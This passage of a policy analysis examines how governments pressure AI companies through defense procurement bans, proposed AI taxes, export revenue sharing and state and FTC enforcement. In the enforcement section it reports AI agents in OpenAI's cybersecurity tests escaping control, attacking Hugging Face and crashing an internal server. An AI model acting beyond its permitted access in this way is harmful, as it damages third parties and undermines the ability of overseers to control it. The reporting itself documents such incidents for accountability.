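- **Washington.** The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would, since it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018.

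The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and defense contractors may use it for other customers. But keeping Claude out of only one part of a company is awkward. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Even under the narrow exclusion, Anthropic could therefore lose business that the Pentagon has no power to forbid.

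The ban has not crippled Anthropic, and the government cited the company's growth in court as evidence that the ban did little harm. Lin gave this evidence little weight because the injunction had suspended the broadest parts of the ban after only four weeks.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes but said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its contract referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on both subjects. After criticism, OpenAI added a term saying the military would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of its safety filters and ran the models from the cloud, with its own security-cleared staff involved.

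Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that soon leaked. That was too harsh, because OpenAI runs its models from the cloud and can see and block some misuse, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. But limits that refer to current policy are weaker than Anthropic's. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not rule out every autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon can change that policy.

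Google reportedly agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the models are not intended for mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

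| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all lawful uses | No | Yes | Yes, reportedly |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned in its terms | Intentional surveillance banned in its contract | "Not intended", reportedly |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned in its terms | Limited by law and Pentagon policy | "Not intended" without human oversight, reportedly |

The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic failed in its immediate aim. Anthropic had already given up most of its limits during ordinary negotiations, but it kept the last two even after the threats, the ban and the loss in the D.C. Circuit. Amodei thought giving them up would go against the company's purpose, and the contract was too small to justify that.

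The pressure may have worked better on other companies. Before OpenAI and Google signed, they had seen what could happen to a company that refused, although both also wanted the business and might have accepted the term anyway. Their deals made the Pentagon less dependent on Claude, so the ban did it less harm.

### Federal rules on neutrality and permitted use

The administration has also used contracts to influence the output of AI models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only large language models that meet two requirements. Models must give truthful answers when users ask for facts, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor ideological positions. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as one such position. If an agency ends a contract because a model doesn't meet these requirements,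 the company may have to pay the cost of removing it.

A company can partly comply by disclosing the instructions it gives its model and the results of its tests. This makes the order milder than its title suggests, and disclosure is useful to any buyer. But neutrality is hard to define. Some officials might call a model partisan for truthfully explaining the evidence for human-caused climate change. Companies that can't predict how officials will judge an answer may avoid anything that could annoy those officials. A later president could also keep the rule but reverse its definition of neutrality.

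In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, proposed extending the Pentagon's approach to civilian agencies. Its draft terms would have given the government a license to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. They would also have barred models from refusing requests because of a company's discretionary policies.

That wording could be hard to apply. A model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent because its developer trained it to refuse, but a government chemist can have lawful reasons to ask. A special version for chemists would solve that problem, but removing the refusal for every federal employee would make misuse easier. Anthropic had handled a similar problem by building separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers.

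### Europe's most sensitive contracts

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed eligibility rules that would keep US cloud companies out of the most sensitive public contracts. The European Parliament and national governments would have to approve the proposal before it became law.

European officials worry that Washington could use American companies against them. A 2018 law lets US authorities order an American cloud company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French data. The Fable 5 order added to this worry.

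The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change its terms, whereas the Commission's objection is about which government can give a company orders. Microsoft could not resolve that objection with better security or a promise to resist such orders, because it would still have to obey American law.

A US company could instead give up control of part of its business. France already limits foreign ownership of the cloud companies it certifies for sensitive data. Google responded by licensing its technology to S3NS, a company that the French defense group Thales controls. The Commission's proposal could encourage more such arrangements, which would leave American companies with some of the revenue but less control over the service.

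The proposal could also affect AI companies that don't run their own clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on American cloud companies, so a European ministry that had to avoid those clouds might be unable to use their models. That would help European developers such as Mistral. But by one estimate American companies have about 70% of the European cloud market, and ministries that switched might pay more for a less capable service. Limiting the rule to the most sensitive contracts reduces these drawbacks but leaves most American sales in Europe unaffected.

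### When choosing a supplier becomes punishment

A government can usually refuse to buy from a company, and both courts accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing their government contracts because of what they say, although courts must also consider the government's needs as a buyer. The case involved a trash hauler in Kansas who had lost a county contract after criticizing local officials.

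When a company argues publicly about a contract, it is hard to tell whether officials are responding to its speech or to the business disagreement. One test is to imagine a company that refused the same term but never criticized anyone. If officials would have treated that company the same way, they were responding to the refusal.

The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon would have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even without the company's public advocacy. Judge Katsas's reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length, relies on the order of events. Anthropic campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. In January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and negotiations continued. The Pentagon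 acted only after Anthropic's final refusal.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from mostly the same events. The limits had been in Anthropic's contracts for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and announced it the day after Amodei's public statement. The government also said in court that it feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If that was its fear, signing would not have removed the risk, so Anthropic's refusal to sign does not fully explain the ban.

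The timing of the measures doesn't show whether they were a response to Amodei's refusal or to his criticism, because his statement contained both. The scope of each measure is better evidence, since a buyer's needs can explain some of the measures but not others.

| What officials ordered | Could a buyer's needs explain it? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops using Claude | Yes. It wanted a tool without the supplier's limits. |
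| Contractors stop using Claude in work for the Pentagon | Possibly. The same limits could affect their work. |
| Every federal agency stops using Claude | Hardly. The housing finance agency doesn't wage war. |
| Military suppliers stop all business with Anthropic | No. The government conceded that no law authorized it. |

By this test, the administration went from choosing a supplier to punishing one when its actions extended beyond military work. The exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld is closer to an ordinary purchasing decision, though the Pentagon could have achieved most of it with less damage by ending its contract and writing the "any lawful use" term into its contractors' agreements. When officials call a supplier a national security risk, whether at a press conference or in a formal finding, other customers hear it too.

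Advance notice is another useful sign, because a buyer with a genuine safety concern should want to know if it is mistaken. With notice, Anthropic could quickly have explained that it had no way to shut down an installed model. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's objections after the exclusion because of the need to act fast. But the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it probably had time to hear them first.

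In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not use it to control what the groups said elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an agency can probably require that the chatbot it buys give neutral answers, but it probably cannot require the company to change the chatbot it sells to everyone else. The company may change both anyway, because maintaining two versions costs more.

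To avoid Anthropic's experience, a company may argue with the Pentagon only in private. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that the D.C. Circuit's decision will make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes. Voters and Congress would then learn less about how the military wants to use AI, including in ways they might want to forbid.

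## Taxes paid in cash

An AI company can turn down a government contract, but it has to pay whatever taxes Congress sets. A tax can raise money and discourage the activity it falls on, but Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that these aims conflict. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

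Suppose a company sells a million AI-written reports a year at $1 each. A 2-cent tax on each report would put off few customers and raise nearly $20,000. A $5 tax would put off almost everyone, and would raise $15,000 if customers still bought 3,000 reports. A government should choose the larger tax only if it cares more about reducing the number of reports than about raising money.

Most of the AI taxes before Congress have low rates because their sponsors mainly want to raise money for workers who lose their jobs. Whether such a tax also gives the government leverage depends on what the company can do to pay less.

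### One company, five taxes

A hypothetical company has $30 billion in revenue and $40 billion in costs, half of which go to computing power. Its data centers use 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Investors value it at $852 billion, the same as OpenAI, but the company's other figures are illustrative.

| Tax | Calculation | What the company pays |
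|---|---|---|
| 21% of profits | It lost $10 billion | Nothing |
| 2% of revenue | 2% of $30 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2% of spending on computing power | 2% of $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 17.5 billion kilowatt-hours | $0.18 billion |
| One-time 5% stock tax | 5% of $852 billion | $42.6 billion in shares |

If the company never grew, the revenue tax would take 71 years to raise as much as the stock tax. But the Treasury could spend the revenue tax's $0.6 billion a year immediately, and would keep the money if the company failed. The stock tax's $42.6 billion is only what investors currently think the shares are worth. Unlike the stock tax, the cash taxes would also add to the company's losses.

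A profit tax can raise more than a revenue tax once the company becomes profitable. Suppose its revenue later reaches $100 billion and its costs $60 billion. It can subtract the earlier $10 billion loss from its $40 billion profit, so it owes 21% of $30 billion, or $6.3 billion. The 2% revenue tax would raise only $2 billion.

### Profits and revenue

A profits tax changes a company's decisions less than most taxes do. If releasing a model early would earn $500 million, a 21% tax leaves $395 million, so releasing early still looks better than waiting. High rates can discourage investment. Companies also avoid the tax by moving software rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying it license fees.

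In GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Jeremy Bearer-Friend, who helped devise the stock tax, complained that AI companies are "pretty much not paying anything in tax." That is plausible for developers that lose money, but Alphabet makes large profits and pays billions in income tax.

Many economists still prefer taxing profits to taxing the use of AI. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI* summarizes their reasoning. Taxing someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter does little economic harm, but taxing a business that uses it to plan an advertising campaign discourages the use of a helpful tool. It is more efficient to let the business use as much AI as it finds worthwhile and then tax its profits.

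Gordon and Patel would go further and tax income from capital, such as profits and gains on shares, more heavily across the whole economy. Official forecasters expect the federal debt to reach 175% of national income by 2056. In research that Gordon and Patel cite, it would still reach about 126% in the most favorable AI scenario, partly because the tax system takes so little of investors' income. A narrow AI tax could not close a gap of that size.

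A revenue tax has the advantage of reaching companies that lose money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its use of AI. In February, Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz planned a tax with rates that rise with revenue. Companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable profits.

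A company facing such a tax would raise its prices or give up its least profitable sales. Resellers would suffer most, because a reseller that keeps 5 cents of every dollar in sales as profit would lose two-fifths of it to a 2% tax. A large company could avoid some of the tax by bundling AI with other products. If it sold office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month, it could tell the tax authorities that the assistant accounted for only $1.

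### The token tax

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Developers commonly charge business customers by the token. The most detailed plan to tax tokens is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress on August 6, 2026. The tax would pay for jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care.

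A company would pay the larger of 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process and 3% of its revenue from AI services, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Both rates would rise when unemployment exceeds 5%. Casar said in an interview, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, that the revenue calculation would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

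The revenue calculation would usually produce the larger bill. The example company would owe $0.9 billion on its revenue, and the token calculation would exceed that only if its tokens were worth more than $45 billion. This could happen at a company that gives away a lot of AI. If its tokens would have sold for $60 billion, the company would owe $1.2 billion and could reduce that by giving free users shorter answers.

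Casar argues that a tax on AI would raise more money when AI put more people out of work, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. But the rates depend on unemployment from any cause. If a banking crisis pushed unemployment to 8%, AI companies would pay more even if they had replaced no workers.

A tax on the value of tokens adjusts automatically when token prices fall, unlike a fixed charge per token. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, puts the recent fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year. If a million tokens sell for $10, a charge of 10 cents per million is 1% of the price. After a 200-fold fall, they sell for 5 cents, and the same charge is twice the price. Congress would have to keep changing the charge even if prices fell much more slowly.

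The investor Mark Cuban wants a token tax partly because it would push companies to use less energy, Digital Today reported. They might, for example, store common answers instead of generating them again. But tokens are a poor measure of energy, because a large model can use many times more energy per token than a small one. Companies also use AI filters to check requests and answers for misuse and block it. If the tokens these filters process counted toward the tax, a company could reduce its tax bill by checking less.

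Customers could avoid a token tax by switching to a foreign provider or by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Cuban would exempt open-source models. Casar's bill would instead tax a business that deploys an open-weight model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This would be hard to enforce because a business could install the model and then not replace employees who leave, and tax officials would struggle to prove that the model was the reason.

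### Electricity and computing power

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the energy that data centers use, with bigger centers paying more, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*. Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* suggests that the government could charge by the kilowatt-hour. Electricity is easier to measure than tokens because data centers already have meters.

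Warren says one AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. That is about 1.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $11 million a year. The operator might buy more efficient chips or cooling equipment in response. It probably wouldn't do much less computing, because the chips in such a center can cost billions of dollars and it would lose far more by leaving them idle than by paying the tax.

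If the energy tax rate rose with a data center's size, a company could lower its bill by building two medium-sized centers instead of one large one. It could also build abroad, or generate its own power if officials relied on the electricity company's meter. The tax would apply equally to electricity used to test a model for dangerous abilities and electricity used to make it more capable.

*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by Senator Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, suggests a low single-digit percentage tax on the revenue of American data centers. Most centers that contain equipment from before 2024 would pay less. A company that runs its own AI in its own data center has no sales of computing to tax, so for the largest companies the proposal would estimate that revenue as their costs plus a normal profit. If a center cost $10 billion a year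 to run and the markup were 10%, the company would pay tax on $11 billion.

The white paper covers data centers in space but leaves open how to treat those in other countries. A high tax could therefore send new construction to Canada or the Gulf, where American officials would have less control over it.

A tax on the computing power used to train models would come closest to targeting frontier AI companies, since the most capable models need the most training. Companies would respond by training fewer or smaller models and looking for more efficient methods. Gordon and Patel note that greater efficiency would shrink the tax base. It would also weaken the government's leverage, because a company could build an equally capable model and pay less tax. Companies could also avoid the tax through distillation, because copying an existing model's abilities takes much less computing power.

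Opponents of taxing computing power also argue that workers need good tools to earn more, so a tax on machines hurts workers. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in December 2025 that this would stop being true once advanced AI and robots could replace people. The economist Brian Albrecht countered that it stays true until machines have replaced people completely.

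### Tax breaks that already steer companies

Congress already influences AI companies by letting them pay less tax. Since 2025, businesses have again been able to deduct the full cost of US research in the year they spend the money. They must spread the deduction for research abroad over 15 years, which gives them a reason to hire researchers in the US.

Companies can also deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, a rule known as 100% bonus depreciation. A profitable cloud company that buys $10 billion of chips can cut its tax bill by $2.1 billion that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $420 million each year. The total is the same, but the company gets the money sooner and can buy more chips with it. A company that is losing money has no tax bill to cut, so the rule helps Amazon and Microsoft more directly than it helps the developers that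 rent their computers.

Wyden's staff would end the immediate deduction for new data centers, along with two tax breaks for investors in them. They assert that companies would build anyway, since the largest were set to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026. If they are right, ending the deduction would raise a lot of money without slowing construction much, and keeping it gives the government little leverage over the companies.

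Senator Mark Warner would use the same deduction to change how companies build. His bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, would take the deduction away from data centers that use at least 20% of their capacity for AI and make operators report their electricity and water use. But a center could keep the deduction by earning one of the two highest ratings under LEED, an environmental standard for buildings, according to the Tax Foundation. A company could therefore keep it by improving the building, without running fewer chips.

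Many states also exempt data centers from sales tax on equipment. At a 6% rate, an exemption on $10 billion of servers saves the owner $600 million, and the owner saves again when it replaces them a few years later. Virginia's exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). In June 2026, a state senate committee proposed keeping the exemption but charging data centers a fee on their diesel generators, which would encourage them to install cleaner backup power.

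Researchers disagree about how much such exemptions affect where companies build. In 2019 the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by data center companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. But the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of state and local incentives for all kinds of businesses and concluded in 2018 that the incentives probably decided the location of 2% to 25% of projects.

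Both estimates could be right. A data center spends unusually large amounts on equipment and can serve customers hundreds of miles away, so a sales tax matters more to it than to most businesses. But the Virginia figure applies to one state dropping its exemption while others keep theirs. If every state dropped its exemption, companies would have little reason to move. Access to electricity may also matter more now than it did in 2019, because new data centers often wait years for a grid connection.

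Tax exemptions give states some leverage because states can attach conditions to them. Virginia, for example, requires at least $150 million in investment and, in most places, 50 new jobs. But exemptions leave less money for other public services. AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* warns that schools lose money when local governments waive property taxes, their largest source of funding.

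### A quarter of Nvidia's China sales

New taxes need an act of Congress, but President Trump found a way to charge the chipmaker Nvidia without one. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. That August the administration agreed to allow the sales if Nvidia paid the government 15% of the revenue. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* reported that Nvidia was waiting for a written rule before paying.

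In December 2025 Trump extended the idea of taking a share of Nvidia's China chip sales to the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers a year later that Trump had first asked for 50%. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

The government collects this money by an odd route. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, which could go straight to China. Under a January 2026 rule, they must first go to the United States for testing. Nvidia then owes a 25% tariff for importing them, although chips for most American uses are exempt. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out three legal objections:

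- **The ban on license fees.** The export control law forbids any fee in connection with an application for an export license. The government can reply that it is charging for imports, and that chips made in the United States would avoid the tariff.
- **The limits of the tariff law.** The president may use tariffs to "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. Here the government seems to want the chips to enter the country so that it can tax them. Supporters answer that the tariff encourages companies to make chips in America, and that courts usually give presidents some freedom under this law.
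- **The constitutional ban on export taxes.** The government collects the money when the chips arrive, not when they leave. But the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and insurance for exports because they burdened the act of exporting.

The third objection is the most serious for the government, because Congress could change the first two laws but can't authorize a tax on exports. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, adds that the payments are in substance a tax, which only Congress may impose. The exemptions for American buyers support that view, since they leave the tariff falling mostly on chips bound for China.

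Nvidia has little reason to sue, because if it won, the government might stop issuing the licenses. Dong suggests other possible challengers, such as cloud companies that lose Chinese customers or states that collect less income tax from Nvidia. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but asked only to see company records.

The revenue-sharing arrangement changed the government's behavior more than Nvidia's, since Nvidia had long wanted to sell to China. The Commerce Department, whose default had been to refuse licenses for chips like the H200, began judging applications case by case and approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, Cameron reports. The Treasury would collect about $2.5 billion on every $10 billion in sales. The Progressive Policy Institute objects that officials should decide on export licenses on security grounds, and that a share of the revenue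 makes it tempting to approve sales. The government therefore has a conflict of interest similar to that of a regulator that owns part of the company it regulates, even though it owns no Nvidia shares.

So far the government has collected much less than that. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). A 25% charge on those sales comes to about $600 million. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

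### Taxing a skipped safety test

Taxes work best on things that officials can count and that do more harm as the amount grows, such as electricity from a polluting power station. A skipped safety test is harder to tax. Most untested models may do no damage, while one might do enormous harm, and officials can't tell which is which from a company's revenue or energy use.

Congress could charge companies a higher tax rate if they release models before testing them. Suppose the company with $30 billion in annual revenue could gain $500 million by releasing a model early, but had to pay an extra 2% tax on all its revenue until it finished the test. If that took a year, the surcharge would come to $600 million, and the company would do better to wait. But if it finished the test a month after the release, it would owe only $50 million and still come out $450 million ahead.

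A much higher rate would make the tax large enough to deter misconduct, but it would then effectively be a fine. A modest charge can also make misconduct seem acceptable. When day-care centers in an Israeli experiment began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy. An AI company might likewise see the surcharge as the price of an early release.

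Somebody would also have to decide whether the company had properly tested the model. Tax inspectors can check invoices and electricity meters, but they can't easily tell a rigorous test from an easy one. If Congress hired experts who could, it might as well have them order the company to run the test. Tax returns are also confidential, so outside researchers and customers might never learn which companies had paid the tax instead of testing.

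Tax credits have a similar weakness. A credit for safety spending would pay companies to run more tests, but not to act on bad results. Taxes are also a poor way to stop a company from lying to regulators or helping a government spy on its citizens, because lawmakers want none of that conduct, even if it is taxed. Hamilton Nolan writes in *We Already Have Everything We Need to Regulate AI* that taxes can make an activity less profitable, while laws can forbid it.

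## Lawsuits, investigations and settlements

American officials often enforce the law by suing companies. Most of these cases end in a settlement rather than a ruling. Companies also often change their conduct while officials are still investigating, because they hope to avoid a lawsuit or to look responsible if one comes.

### From subpoena to judgment

| Stage | What happens | Why a company might change its conduct |
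|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Officials demand documents and testimony, usually by subpoena | A fault it has already fixed is harder to sue over |
| Complaint | Officials publish their accusations and say what they want from the court | Customers and investors read them |
| Disclosure | Each side hands over documents and questions witnesses under oath | Settling early keeps embarrassing documents private |
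| Injunction | A judge orders the company to do or stop something, sometimes before trial | Disobeying is contempt of court, which brings further fines |
| Settlement or judgment | The two sides agree on terms, or the court decides | The terms or the judgment require it |

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

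Before the state sued, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. California's reporting law might never have revealed the others, because it covers so few kinds of accident. Even so, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and describes its answers as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Now that the state has sued, it can ask for the rest as evidence.

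OpenAI had started to change its testing before Bonta announced the investigation. In an August 26 report, it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to act after its models hacked another business. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that California was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

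The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The total depends mainly on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by each defendant, the penalty is $400,000. If the judge instead finds that OpenAI misled a million Californians about its safety practices, and counts each person as one violation by each defendant, the penalty is $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson after a judge had counted its misleading marketing materials about surgical mesh one by one.

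An injunction can come much sooner than a final judgment. When Anthropic sued over the government's ban, a judge blocked most of it 17 days later. But judges usually grant an early injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would suffer serious harm by waiting.

### How two states set terms for OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not have to sue OpenAI to win a say over how it makes safety decisions. They had this leverage because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and states supervise charities. California's attorney general protects charitable assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", as WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* explains.

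When OpenAI planned to restructure so that it could raise money more easily, either official could have asked a court to stop it, arguing that the charity was giving up its assets too cheaply or abandoning its purpose. Delaware began its review in October 2024 and hired an outside financial adviser. California investigated for a year and a half.

A long lawsuit would have hurt OpenAI even if it had eventually won, because a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could have shrunk from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. In May 2025, after talks with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control. That October it accepted further terms, and the two states agreed not to object to the restructuring.

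The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main ones:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. |
| Releases | The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions. |
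| Board membership | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, most of whom must be independent. At least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. |
| Observation | The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that directors receive about safety. |
| Notice to the state | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself or a move out of the state. |
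| Contact with the state | Senior company staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee do so twice a year. |

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has more power than an ordinary board observer. Kolter can't vote on the company's board, but the committee can stop a release that the board wants. However, the Foundation chose Kolter, and the agreement doesn't require the chair to tell the state what happens at board meetings, so officials depend on what OpenAI tells them at their regular meetings with the company.

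The 21 days' notice gives California's attorney general time to hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, and to go to court if necessary, but it doesn't give the state a veto. The Foundation must also approve most new shares that carry votes for directors, so a voluntary deal that gave the federal government such shares would probably need the Foundation's consent.

### Enforcing the terms

If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue in San Francisco's Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no fines and is weaker than a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds a company to stated conduct, with penalties for breach. If OpenAI released a model that the safety committee had halted, California would first have to win a court order, and OpenAI would be in contempt only if it then disobeyed that order.

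There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up others. The company had not resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which has checked OpenAI's record against each of the terms. The testimony is evidence against a critic's claim, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) the previous October, that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. It also shows how a private lawsuit can bring out information that helps officials supervise a company.

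The Hugging Face attack is more worrying. On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it was not required. Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The agreement gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI both develops and releases models, but outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about these events. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

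California's November lawsuit is based on consumer protection and public nuisance laws rather than on the 2025 agreement. One likely reason is that the consumer protection law carries penalties. The state can also argue that OpenAI misled the public without showing what the committee knew.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices under a 1914 law. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

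Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC can compare a company's promises with its conduct. A company that promises to test every model in isolation takes a legal risk if its engineers don't. This gives companies a reason to promise less. California partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish safety plans, so they can't avoid the risk by saying nothing.

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands run to about 50 pages for each company. They cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On October 26 the agency also demanded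 testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

The investigation is not publicly known to have changed either company's models. Its clearest effect so far is that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change how it designs its models.

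Anthropic had also told investors to expect more government scrutiny than its competitors, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence is mixed. The demand arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares, and Anthropic is the only recipient the FTC has named. But OpenAI received a similar demand for documents, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies would also have to testify. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so no Democrat remained on the commission to object if the White House chose the agency's targets.

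If the FTC finds a violation, the likely result is a consent order, the agency's version of a consent decree, which often lasts 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but a company that breaks an order can face fines of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy practices in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that order. The settlement also required a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Mark Zuckerberg could not dismiss alone, and made Zuckerberg certify every quarter that the company was complying.

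A later administration can undo these orders. In December 2025 the FTC canceled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, and cited Trump's AI policy as a reason.

### Chatbots and children

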